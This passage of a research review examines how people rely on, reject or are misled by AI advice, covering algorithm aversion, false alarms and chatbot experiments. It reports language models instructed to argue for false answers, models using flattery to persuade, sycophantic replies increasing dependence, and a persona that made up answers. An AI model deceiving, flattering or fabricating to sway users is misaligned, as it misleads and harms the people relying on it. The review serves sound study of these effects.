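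The finding that advice gets too little weight on average is consistent with the experiments in which wrong advice misled radiologists, because even underweighted advice can tip a close decision the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" more narrowly, to mean giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own. By that definition, their radiologists showed the opposite, "automation neglect", but they did not necessarily seek out and weigh all the evidence.

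Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose each patient, taking account of the radiologists' time. The best choice was usually the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and seldom the radiologist with AI advice. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, using both would be best for many more patients. The study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Any mistakes that the panel shared with the AI would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

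The radiologists gained nothing on average, while the ChatBench workers gained a great deal, although both groups appear to have given the advice too little weight. A likely reason is that the ChatBench workers had more to gain. Working alone, they were right 61% of the time, and the systems helping them were right far more often, so even clumsy use of the advice improved their answers.

### When the team beats both

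Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Whether combining humans and AI was useful depended on what the combination was compared with.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
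|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better work with AI than without it, but the combination usually did not outperform the better of the two working alone. When a person has to make the decision, the relevant comparison is with that person working without AI. An organisation that is free to let either one work alone needs to know whether the combination outperforms both.

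Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Their example is an experiment in which people did different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

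A simpler explanation for the hotel reviews is that the participants had almost nothing to add to the AI's answers, as in the similar experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Under Kong and colleagues' accuracy formula, even perfect weighting of fully independent evidence would raise accuracy only from the AI's 73% to about 73.4%.

The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. When the task was to decide between fixed options, the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19), but its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work contains routine parts that people can leave to the AI, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI both do the whole job and the person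 then chooses between their answers.

These averages are weak evidence about any particular system. Real differences between experiments, rather than chance, account for 97.7% of the variation in results, and most of the experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. If AI systems have since overtaken people at more tasks, more decisions now fall into the group where combining human and AI judgement reduced accuracy.

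In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance between the person and the AI. Their combined result was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work is better than giving advice.

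## Mistrust: why people reject good advice

On average, the ChatBench workers gave the AI's evidence too little weight. One possible cause of such under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

People can reject an algorithm's advice without being averse to algorithms. Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as a poor risk because she has just lost her job, but the loan officer has seen her signed contract for a new one. His doubt is justified, and he would equally doubt a colleague who hadn't seen the contract. A patient may accept that software would diagnose her just as accurately as a doctor, but still want a doctor to listen to her and explain the diagnosis. Evidence about accuracy might not change her mind, because her preference is based on how she is treated as a person.

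A forecaster who prefers her own estimate to a model's may be overrating herself rather than distrusting algorithms, and might dismiss a colleague's estimate as quickly. To detect algorithm aversion, researchers need an algorithm at least as accurate as the person, and preferably a human adviser for comparison.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people predicted how well MBA students had done relative to their classmates, using application details such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first did 15 practice cases and saw the true results alongside the model's predictions, their own, or both. A control group skipped the practice.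 Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions for ten more students or on their own.

The model's errors were genuine. In the practice round, its predictions missed the true percentile by about 23 points on average, while the participants' predictions missed by 27. Participants who had seen the model's predictions were significantly less likely to choose it, even if it had done better than they had. Seeing their own errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose their own predictions. On average, participants would have earned $1.78 with the model and $1.38 without it.

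The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, and in a task where the model had a much larger advantage. In that task, people estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, but it made no sense for them to switch to their own predictions. If the MBA students' percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50 every time would miss by 25 points on average. The model did slightly better than that, and the participants did slightly worse.

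Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Seeing the algorithm's predictions lowered confidence ratings for the algorithm in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing human predictions lowered ratings for the human in only one.

Another measure fits the argument less well. In the larger of the two airline experiments, with 1,036 participants, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got about 6 right and the participants about 2. People who had seen both sets of predictions expected about 16 and 9, roughly half as many in each case.

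People who had seen the model perform were still about as confident in it as in the human forecaster, yet most of them chose the human. They may have expected people to improve. Participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently and humans better at learning from mistakes. But participants received no feedback during the paid predictions, so they had no results to learn from.

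### A small amount of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted 20 pupils' percentiles on a mathematics test, knowing that the statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, 76% chose it, and their predictions were more accurate as a result.

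The second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

A two-point adjustment can hardly improve a forecast that is typically off by 17.5 points. The participants seem to have wanted some say in the result but cared little how much.

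In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model for later forecasts. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, people had abandoned a model after experience with it.

The form of control affects accuracy. In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,040 people on forecasting airline passenger numbers. Of the people with no control over the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 75% of those who could shift every forecast by up to five ranks and 77% of those who could completely overrule ten of the 20 forecasts. But people who could overrule forecasts were no more accurate overall than people with no control, partly because they strayed further from the model. An organisation that lets staff override a score without limit may therefore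 get more people to use it without getting better decisions.

One group in the mathematics-test experiment saw the model's forecast for each pupil and could use it as they liked, without deciding in advance whether to rely on it. Their answers were 8.2 points from the model's on average, while those of people who didn't see the model's forecasts were 18.7 points away. This group's situation is the closest to that of a doctor or official who receives advice and decides each case. People in the other groups who rejected the model were refusing in advance to rely on it for a whole series of forecasts, so their choices do not show how often they would reject a single piece of correct advice.

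### When people prefer the algorithm

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested for it in *Algorithm appreciation* by giving people identical advice, labelled as coming either from other people or from an algorithm. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, so both labels were truthful. The table shows the average weight people gave the advice under each label.

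| Task | Participants | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting whether one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The advice in these experiments contained no deliberate errors. In the first experiment, the advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164, so relying on it more made people's estimates more accurate.

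The results surprised other researchers. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to predict the outcome of the third experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. On average, they gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. For the best accuracy, people should weigh another person's guess about equally with their own, but give nearly full weight to an average of 314 guesses. Participants therefore fell much further short of the ideal weight with the algorithm.

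In the cooperation experiment described earlier, from *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), an AI label did harm. Participants, who had money at stake, followed advice labelled as an AI's against their own assessment of a partner. This often led to worse outcomes for them and undesired effects on third parties.

### Why the experiments disagree

Findings of aversion and appreciation conflict less than they seem to. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results. Their own participants received no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy.

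Logg and colleagues also used the airline-passenger task, but did not tell people how accurate the model was, and 66% of participants chose its estimate over their own. In the 1,040-person experiment, where people knew the model's average error, only 47% chose it when they could not change its forecasts. The comparison is loose because one experiment asked for a single forecast and the other for 20. Still, telling people a system's error rate may discourage some of them from using it, even if they never see it make a mistake.

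People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When participants chose between the model and another participant's estimate, instead of their own, 88% chose the model. They were about equally confident in the model in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in another participant. Some apparent algorithm aversion may therefore be overconfidence.

Expertise may also make people more likely to reject advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting tasks to 301 people recruited online and 70 professionals in US national security. The online participants gave advice more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave little weight to any advice. When the advice carried the algorithm label, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants', which Logg and colleagues attribute to the professionals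 ignoring the advice.

That conclusion rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on one was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016, which then happened. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, someone who copied the advice on all three questions would have averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The professionals may well be too dismissive of algorithms, but these questions are a poor test of that.

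*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, examined the effect of the task across 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. MIT Sloan (2025), where one of its researchers works, reports that people tend to prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the decision does not need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they tend to prefer humans. This could explain why people readily consult AI about share prices but may want a human doctor to check them for skin cancer, even when the AI is more accurate.

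The experiment on romantic attraction may not be a counterexample, even though people gave more weight to an algorithm on a very personal question. They were predicting a stranger's tastes, so they may not have felt that the answer needed to be tailored to anyone.

Both conditions concern people's perceptions, which may be wrong. A patient who thinks her skin is so unusual that the software will misread it may or may not have good grounds for this. If she just prefers to be treated by a person, she isn't making a claim about accuracy. The conditions therefore help predict when people will reject AI advice, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

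### What people say and what they do

The meta-analysis found that people were more favourable to AI in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour, so surveys may overstate how readily people will follow an AI's advice. These studies may also have differed in their tasks and participants, so the comparison doesn't prove that the same people say one thing and do another. But something similar happened in the 2015 experiments, where people who rated the model and the human equally still mostly chose the human.

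Attitudes to AI do predict some behaviour. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a Lancaster University study, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from humans or from an AI, that was wrong half the time. Among people told the guidance came from an AI, those who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. General trust in other people made no difference among those told it came from humans.

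Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. They base this on an uneven comparison, because someone can trust people in general without thinking they are good at spotting fake faces, while a favourable view of AI probably includes a view of its abilities.

The study also doesn't show that scepticism leads to better decisions in general. Half of the faces were real and the guidance was right half of the time, so it was no better than tossing a coin, and ignoring it was the best policy. If it had been right 90% of the time, sceptics who ignored it would probably have done worse than people who followed it.

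### Alerts that are usually false

People see many errors from warning systems, and they tend to respond less to warnings after a series of false ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Parasuraman and Riley stressed that false alarms are hard to avoid when the dangerous event is rare, even if the system is accurate by most standards.

Suppose software monitors 10,000 hospital patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate. It flags 90% of those 100 patients and 5% of the others.

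| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The software is right about 95% of the patients, but 85% of its alerts are false (495 of 585). In general, the chance that an alert is real is

P(real | alert) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of cases with the problem, s is the share of those cases that the system flags, and f is the share of all other cases that it flags. Here p is 0.01, s is 0.9 and f is 0.05, which gives about 15%. For half of the alerts to be real, f would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% while s stayed the same. Designers can lower f by making the software flag only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more of the patients who need help.

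A nurse may still be wrong to ignore these alerts. Checking them all is worthwhile if finding one deteriorating patient justifies 6.5 checks. But in a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants responded to alarms at about the rate the alarms were true. A nurse who did the same, without knowing which alerts were real, would check 15% of them and find about 14 of the 100 deteriorating patients, instead of the 90 she would find by checking every alert.

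Joachim Meyer (2001) distinguished "compliance", which is acting on an alert, from "reliance", which is trusting the system when it is silent. This is a narrower sense of "reliance" than the usual one. In the hospital example, an alert is right 15% of the time and silence is right 99.9% of the time, so the nurse has reason to doubt the alerts but not the silence. If the software started to miss patients instead, she would have reason to watch the unflagged ones more closely.

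Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether people's trust in an aid's alerts is separate from their trust in its silence. In their experiment, 32 students performed a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for faults. When the aid often missed faults, students trusted its silence less. When it often raised false alarms, they trusted its silence less and were also less willing to act on its alerts. False alarms hurt their overall performance more than misses did.

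This may be partly because people discover a false alarm as soon as they check it, but may never learn of a miss. If people lose confidence in algorithms mainly after seeing them err, as the forecasting experiments suggest, false alarms could damage trust in the whole system.

Doctors dismiss many of the warnings they get from prescribing software, which typically uses fixed rules to detect problems such as allergies and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Not all of these overrides show under-reliance, because many of the alerts were not worth acting on. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 outpatient medication alerts, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about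 a quarter of all alerts. Hospitals that try to lower the override rate without removing the useless alerts could make doctors act on those alerts more often.

### Doctors who gained little from GPT-4

An early trial of a language model seemed to show doctors leaving good advice unused. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and one of the two groups could also use GPT-4. The researchers did not plant errors in the model's answers.

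Doctors' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but that estimate is also imprecise (2 to 30 points).

Some of the doctors may never have received advice that would have helped them, so these scores don't show that they saw correct answers and rejected them. The researchers wrote the prompts for GPT-4's solo run, while the doctors wrote their own, and the ChatBench conversations showed that a user's prompt can make a model less likely to give the right answer. Better prompts would help doctors who didn't receive useful advice more than greater trust would.

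In a later trial by many of the same researchers, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. This shows that doctors can make good use of a language model's help, but the task was different, so the trial doesn't overturn the earlier result.

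## What changes when the adviser is a conversational language model

A conversational language model answers almost any question in fluent prose and can offer counterarguments when the decision-maker disagrees, whereas a hospital alert covers one kind of problem and gives few reasons. The model's advice also often appears without a request, for instance above web search results. Each of these features might increase reliance, but few experiments vary one while holding the others constant.

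### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with delegating part of a task to a tool while continuing to think, as drivers do with GPS. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they limit to particular errors. Most researchers define automation bias more widely, which makes the two ideas largely the same.

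The first experiment used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, at random and each about half the time, with a short justification.

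People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% also includes people who would have given the same wrong answer unaided, because the planted error was the intuitive answer. Accuracy over all the puzzles is a better measure of the harm. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. People with access to it, whether or not they consulted it, got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was faulty. Faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where its answer was faulty. If the whole loss came from those consultations, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they occurred.

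Even with half of the advice wrong, people with the chatbot got about 51% right overall, five percentage points more than people without it. Wrong advice could lower their scores less than those of Skitka's students in the flight simulator, who could solve most problems from the gauges alone. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more faulty answers from the chatbot.

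The experiment recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. Someone who read the chatbot's justification carefully and was convinced would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer without reading it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, so a high rate of following advice does not by itself show that people have stopped thinking.

In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, half of the 450 participants could win money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When participants consulted the chatbot and it gave faulty advice, this group rejected the advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduced cognitive surrender.

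However, the people given incentives and feedback also did much better without advice. On a puzzle with no chatbot, they got 64.2% right, compared with 42.4% for the others. On puzzles with faulty advice, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points with incentives and feedback and about 12 points without them. This comparison is imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it provides no evidence that incentives and feedback reduced the harm from faulty advice. That group may have rejected faulty advice more often simply because they solved more puzzles themselves.

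### Fewer answers of "I don't know"

A decision-maker can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

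The researchers deliberately chose questions the AI would get wrong, asking about details that online text seldom mentions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. Three stronger models failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an AI that is nearly always wrong, not how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

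In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask the AI. In a repeat with stored wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know".

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
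|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. This is clear evidence of over-reliance. Their confidence rose all the same. In the experiment with 812 people, when no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

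Financial incentives made people ask for advice less often and get more answers right when AI was available. In two of the three experiments, they also made people with AI significantly more willing to say "I don't know", though still far less willing than people without AI. Based on the averages in the 843-person experiment, a participant would have lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

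Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation was sensible depends on what people had reason to believe about the AI. Participants stood to win or lose 10 cents, so they could expect to gain money on average by answering whenever their chance of being right was above one half. Someone who thought the AI was right three times in four would answer every question, and the confidence ratings suggest that many participants had roughly that much trust in it. They would have misjudged the AI, but they would still have been considering whether they knew enough to answer. The remedy would then be better information about where the AI fails.

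Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. They also leave open the role of fluency. People may have answered because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made it seem easier to commit to one, or because fluent wording kept them from noticing their own doubt. Isolating the effect of fluency would require presenting the same wrong answer in both polished and clumsy wording, which neither these experiments nor those by Shaw and Nave did.

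### Advice that appears unasked

In the 853-person experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically with the question. Results were much the same as when people had to request it. This shows that unsolicited advice can nearly eliminate "I don't know" answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving advice unasked, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to requested or automatic advice within one experiment.

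The questions were also a poor test of that difference. When people in the 843-person experiment had to ask for advice and had no money at stake, they asked on 5.3 of the six questions on average, so they saw most of the AI's answers anyway. Automatic advice should matter more when people think they can manage alone and would rarely ask. Shaw and Nave's participants, who consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles, would have been a better group for comparing automatic and requested advice.

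### Advice that argues back

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. In each of its four experiments, people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and gave a final answer after each discussion.

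In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not that answer was right. Over the first four questions, it built a record of being always right, always wrong or, in the first two experiments, right half the time. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

The third experiment, with 420 students, also varied the form of the advice. Some students talked with the model, while others saw only a one-line message naming one answer as correct. Half of the students learned the right answer after each question. The fifth question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, so the table shows how often wrong advice made people give up a right answer.

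| Form of advice | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message | No | 19% | 16% |

42% of the students who had a conversation gave up their right answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the one-line message. Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a bare answer, but the message gave no reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's replies from the effect of giving any argument. A third group that read a written explanation and could not reply would have helped separate the two. The number of messages in a conversation had no clear relation to whether the model persuaded the student, which gives some reason to think that the initial argument matters more than the later exchange.

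### Learning that a model is unreliable

Students discounted the unhelpful model only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people about as often as one that had been right four times. The difference in the table, 48% against 38%, could easily be due to chance. The result was the same in the second experiment, which used questions that people felt unsure about. The model persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 89% after a consistently wrong one.

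Even with feedback, people adjusted incompletely. In the first experiment, after people had learned that the model was wrong on all four earlier questions, it still persuaded 61% of them on a question they were unsure about. When there are only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer, but few seem to have treated the model this way.

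Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record. Their third experiment fits this conclusion less well. After a perfect record, the model persuaded 67% of students to abandon a right answer if they had seen the record confirmed, but only 38% if they had not. Feedback may have increased reliance on the good model as well as reducing reliance on the bad one. Users who correctly learn that a system is reliable will be more likely to follow its rare mistakes.

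People without feedback were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet students who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical on the fifth question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer without being sure that the model was wrong.

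When people recognised that the model was unreliable, they couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, people whose adviser was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the model was following instructions to mislead them.

These experiments are an extreme test. Few real assistants are wrong every time, and the researchers did not pay participants for accuracy. A more typical model, wrong on one question in 20, would give its users far fewer chances to notice a problem. Many questions people bring to chatbots, such as whether to change jobs, also have no answer that comes soon enough to learn from.

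### Human advisers and arguments for the truth

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. They ended up agreeing with the model in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. On first questions where the two sides disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%.

The human advisers were other participants, whom the researchers had randomly assigned answers to defend. Many argued for something they had not believed a few minutes earlier. The result therefore doesn't show that people would rely on a language model more than on a physicist or a doctor. It also doesn't isolate the effect of labelling an adviser as a machine, because the instructions called both kinds "an advisor". The model's messages were about four times as long as people's, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for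 people. Participants could have preferred its advice for those reasons alone, although 94% of them guessed correctly that they were talking to an AI.

A good record made only the model more persuasive. On the last question, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half of the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers who knew little about a topic explained even correct answers badly, and so got less credit for being right.

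Jones and colleagues found that true claims were only somewhat easier to defend than false ones, so argument itself gave people weak protection against wrong advice. Across the conversations in which the model's record could not explain the result, the model persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

The truth's advantage depended on how confident people were in their first answer. The researchers estimated it at about one percentage point when people were 50% confident and 17 points when they were 90% confident. Almost all of the advantage came from people who were already right and hard to persuade otherwise. Confidence is an unreliable safeguard, though, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to consult a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when the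 truth has almost no advantage.

Part of the advantage may come from the model's behaviour. It sometimes abandoned a false answer it was told to defend, and almost never abandoned a true one. Without the conversations in which it gave up its answer, the pooled difference fell just short of statistical significance. A model that followed its instructions more strictly might leave people with even less protection, and GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations.

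### Flattery and agreement

Flattery was the tactic most closely linked with successful persuasion. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label features of all 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against human ones. When the model's opening message contained flattery, its odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about 2.5 times as high as when it didn't, after adjusting for several features of the person's first message.

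The link between flattery and persuasion is a correlation, and it may arise because models flatter people who already seem willing to change their minds. The researchers call for an experiment that assigns flattery at random. Flattery can't be the main source of the models' influence, because GPT-5 remained highly persuasive while flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

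Agreement could increase reliance in another way. A model that flatters someone while contradicting her can talk her out of a right answer. If the model simply agrees with her, she keeps her first answer, and when that answer is wrong, the agreement falsely reassures her. Standard measures of reliance don't detect this effect.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence on the effects of chatbots agreeing with users. They ran two experiments with 1,604 people, and in one of them participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic (excessively agreeable or flattering) responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more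 willing to use it again.

The researchers varied how agreeable the responses were, so these experiments support a causal claim that Jones and colleagues' correlation can't. They show that agreement makes people more likely to return to a model. They don't show how many more errors people will accept when they return, because they measured trust and intentions rather than how often people later followed wrong advice. A quarrel between friends also seldom has an answer that researchers can mark as right or wrong.

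### When the model declines to answer

A language model could avoid some wrong advice by refusing to answer when it lacks good information. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react to such refusals. The researchers showed 599 people 18 questions each, with stored responses from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had deliberately made half of the answers wrong. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals.

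People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals. They were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals even though they rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones on a five-point scale. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were more frequent.

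Nahar and colleagues found no evidence that people took a system's occasional refusals as a sign that it answered only when it had good grounds. Participants rated its remaining answers as no more accurate than answers from a system that never refused. If developers train models on ratings like these, they may reward guessing over declining to answer.

The experiment did not measure reliance, since nobody had to act on an answer. Participants had not chosen the questions, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. People might value a refusal more if an error could cost them money or harm their health, much as participants in the film experiments said "I don't know" somewhat more often when money was at stake.

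Nahar and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people questioned an AI-generated persona, a fictional user of the kind that companies use in product research. When asked unanswerable questions, the persona made up an answer 52% of the time, and people accepted more than half of these answers. An assistant that always produces an answer can therefore mislead people on questions where there is no evidence to check.

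### Advisers that speak for an organisation

Many people use language models through an airline, a hospital or an employer. An airline's chatbot may seem more trustworthy than a general-purpose one when it explains the airline's refund policy, because the airline sets that policy. A customer who accepts its answer without checking elsewhere is not obviously careless, since she has gone to what looks like the official source.

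In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research on such systems and found few direct studies. Most of their evidence comes from related tasks, such as searching for products or answering quiz questions with an AI's help. They describe the effect of branding as understudied, and none of the 18 studies in their table compared the same advice with and without an organisation's name.

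A measure of reliance can combine three things: whether a person suspects that an answer may be wrong, whether she checks it, and whether it affects her decision. Nearly all of the studies measured the effect on decisions, but few measured suspicion or checking directly. If customers follow a company's wrong answer, the company can't tell from their final choices whether they never doubted it or doubted it but found no easy way to check. A prominent warning might help customers who never doubted the answer, while a link to the original policy would do more for those who wanted to check.

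In one study that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, members of the public used language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do in ten scenarios. They did no better than people who used their usual resources, although the models did better alone. The errors in the advice were the models' own rather than planted by the researchers. As with the physicians using ChatGPT, people advised by a model that performed well did not necessarily make good decisions.

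### What developers say about dependence

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, one person who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while another may want to improve her own skills. The constitution also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to maximise their engagement or reliance. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to be sycophantic and discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance.

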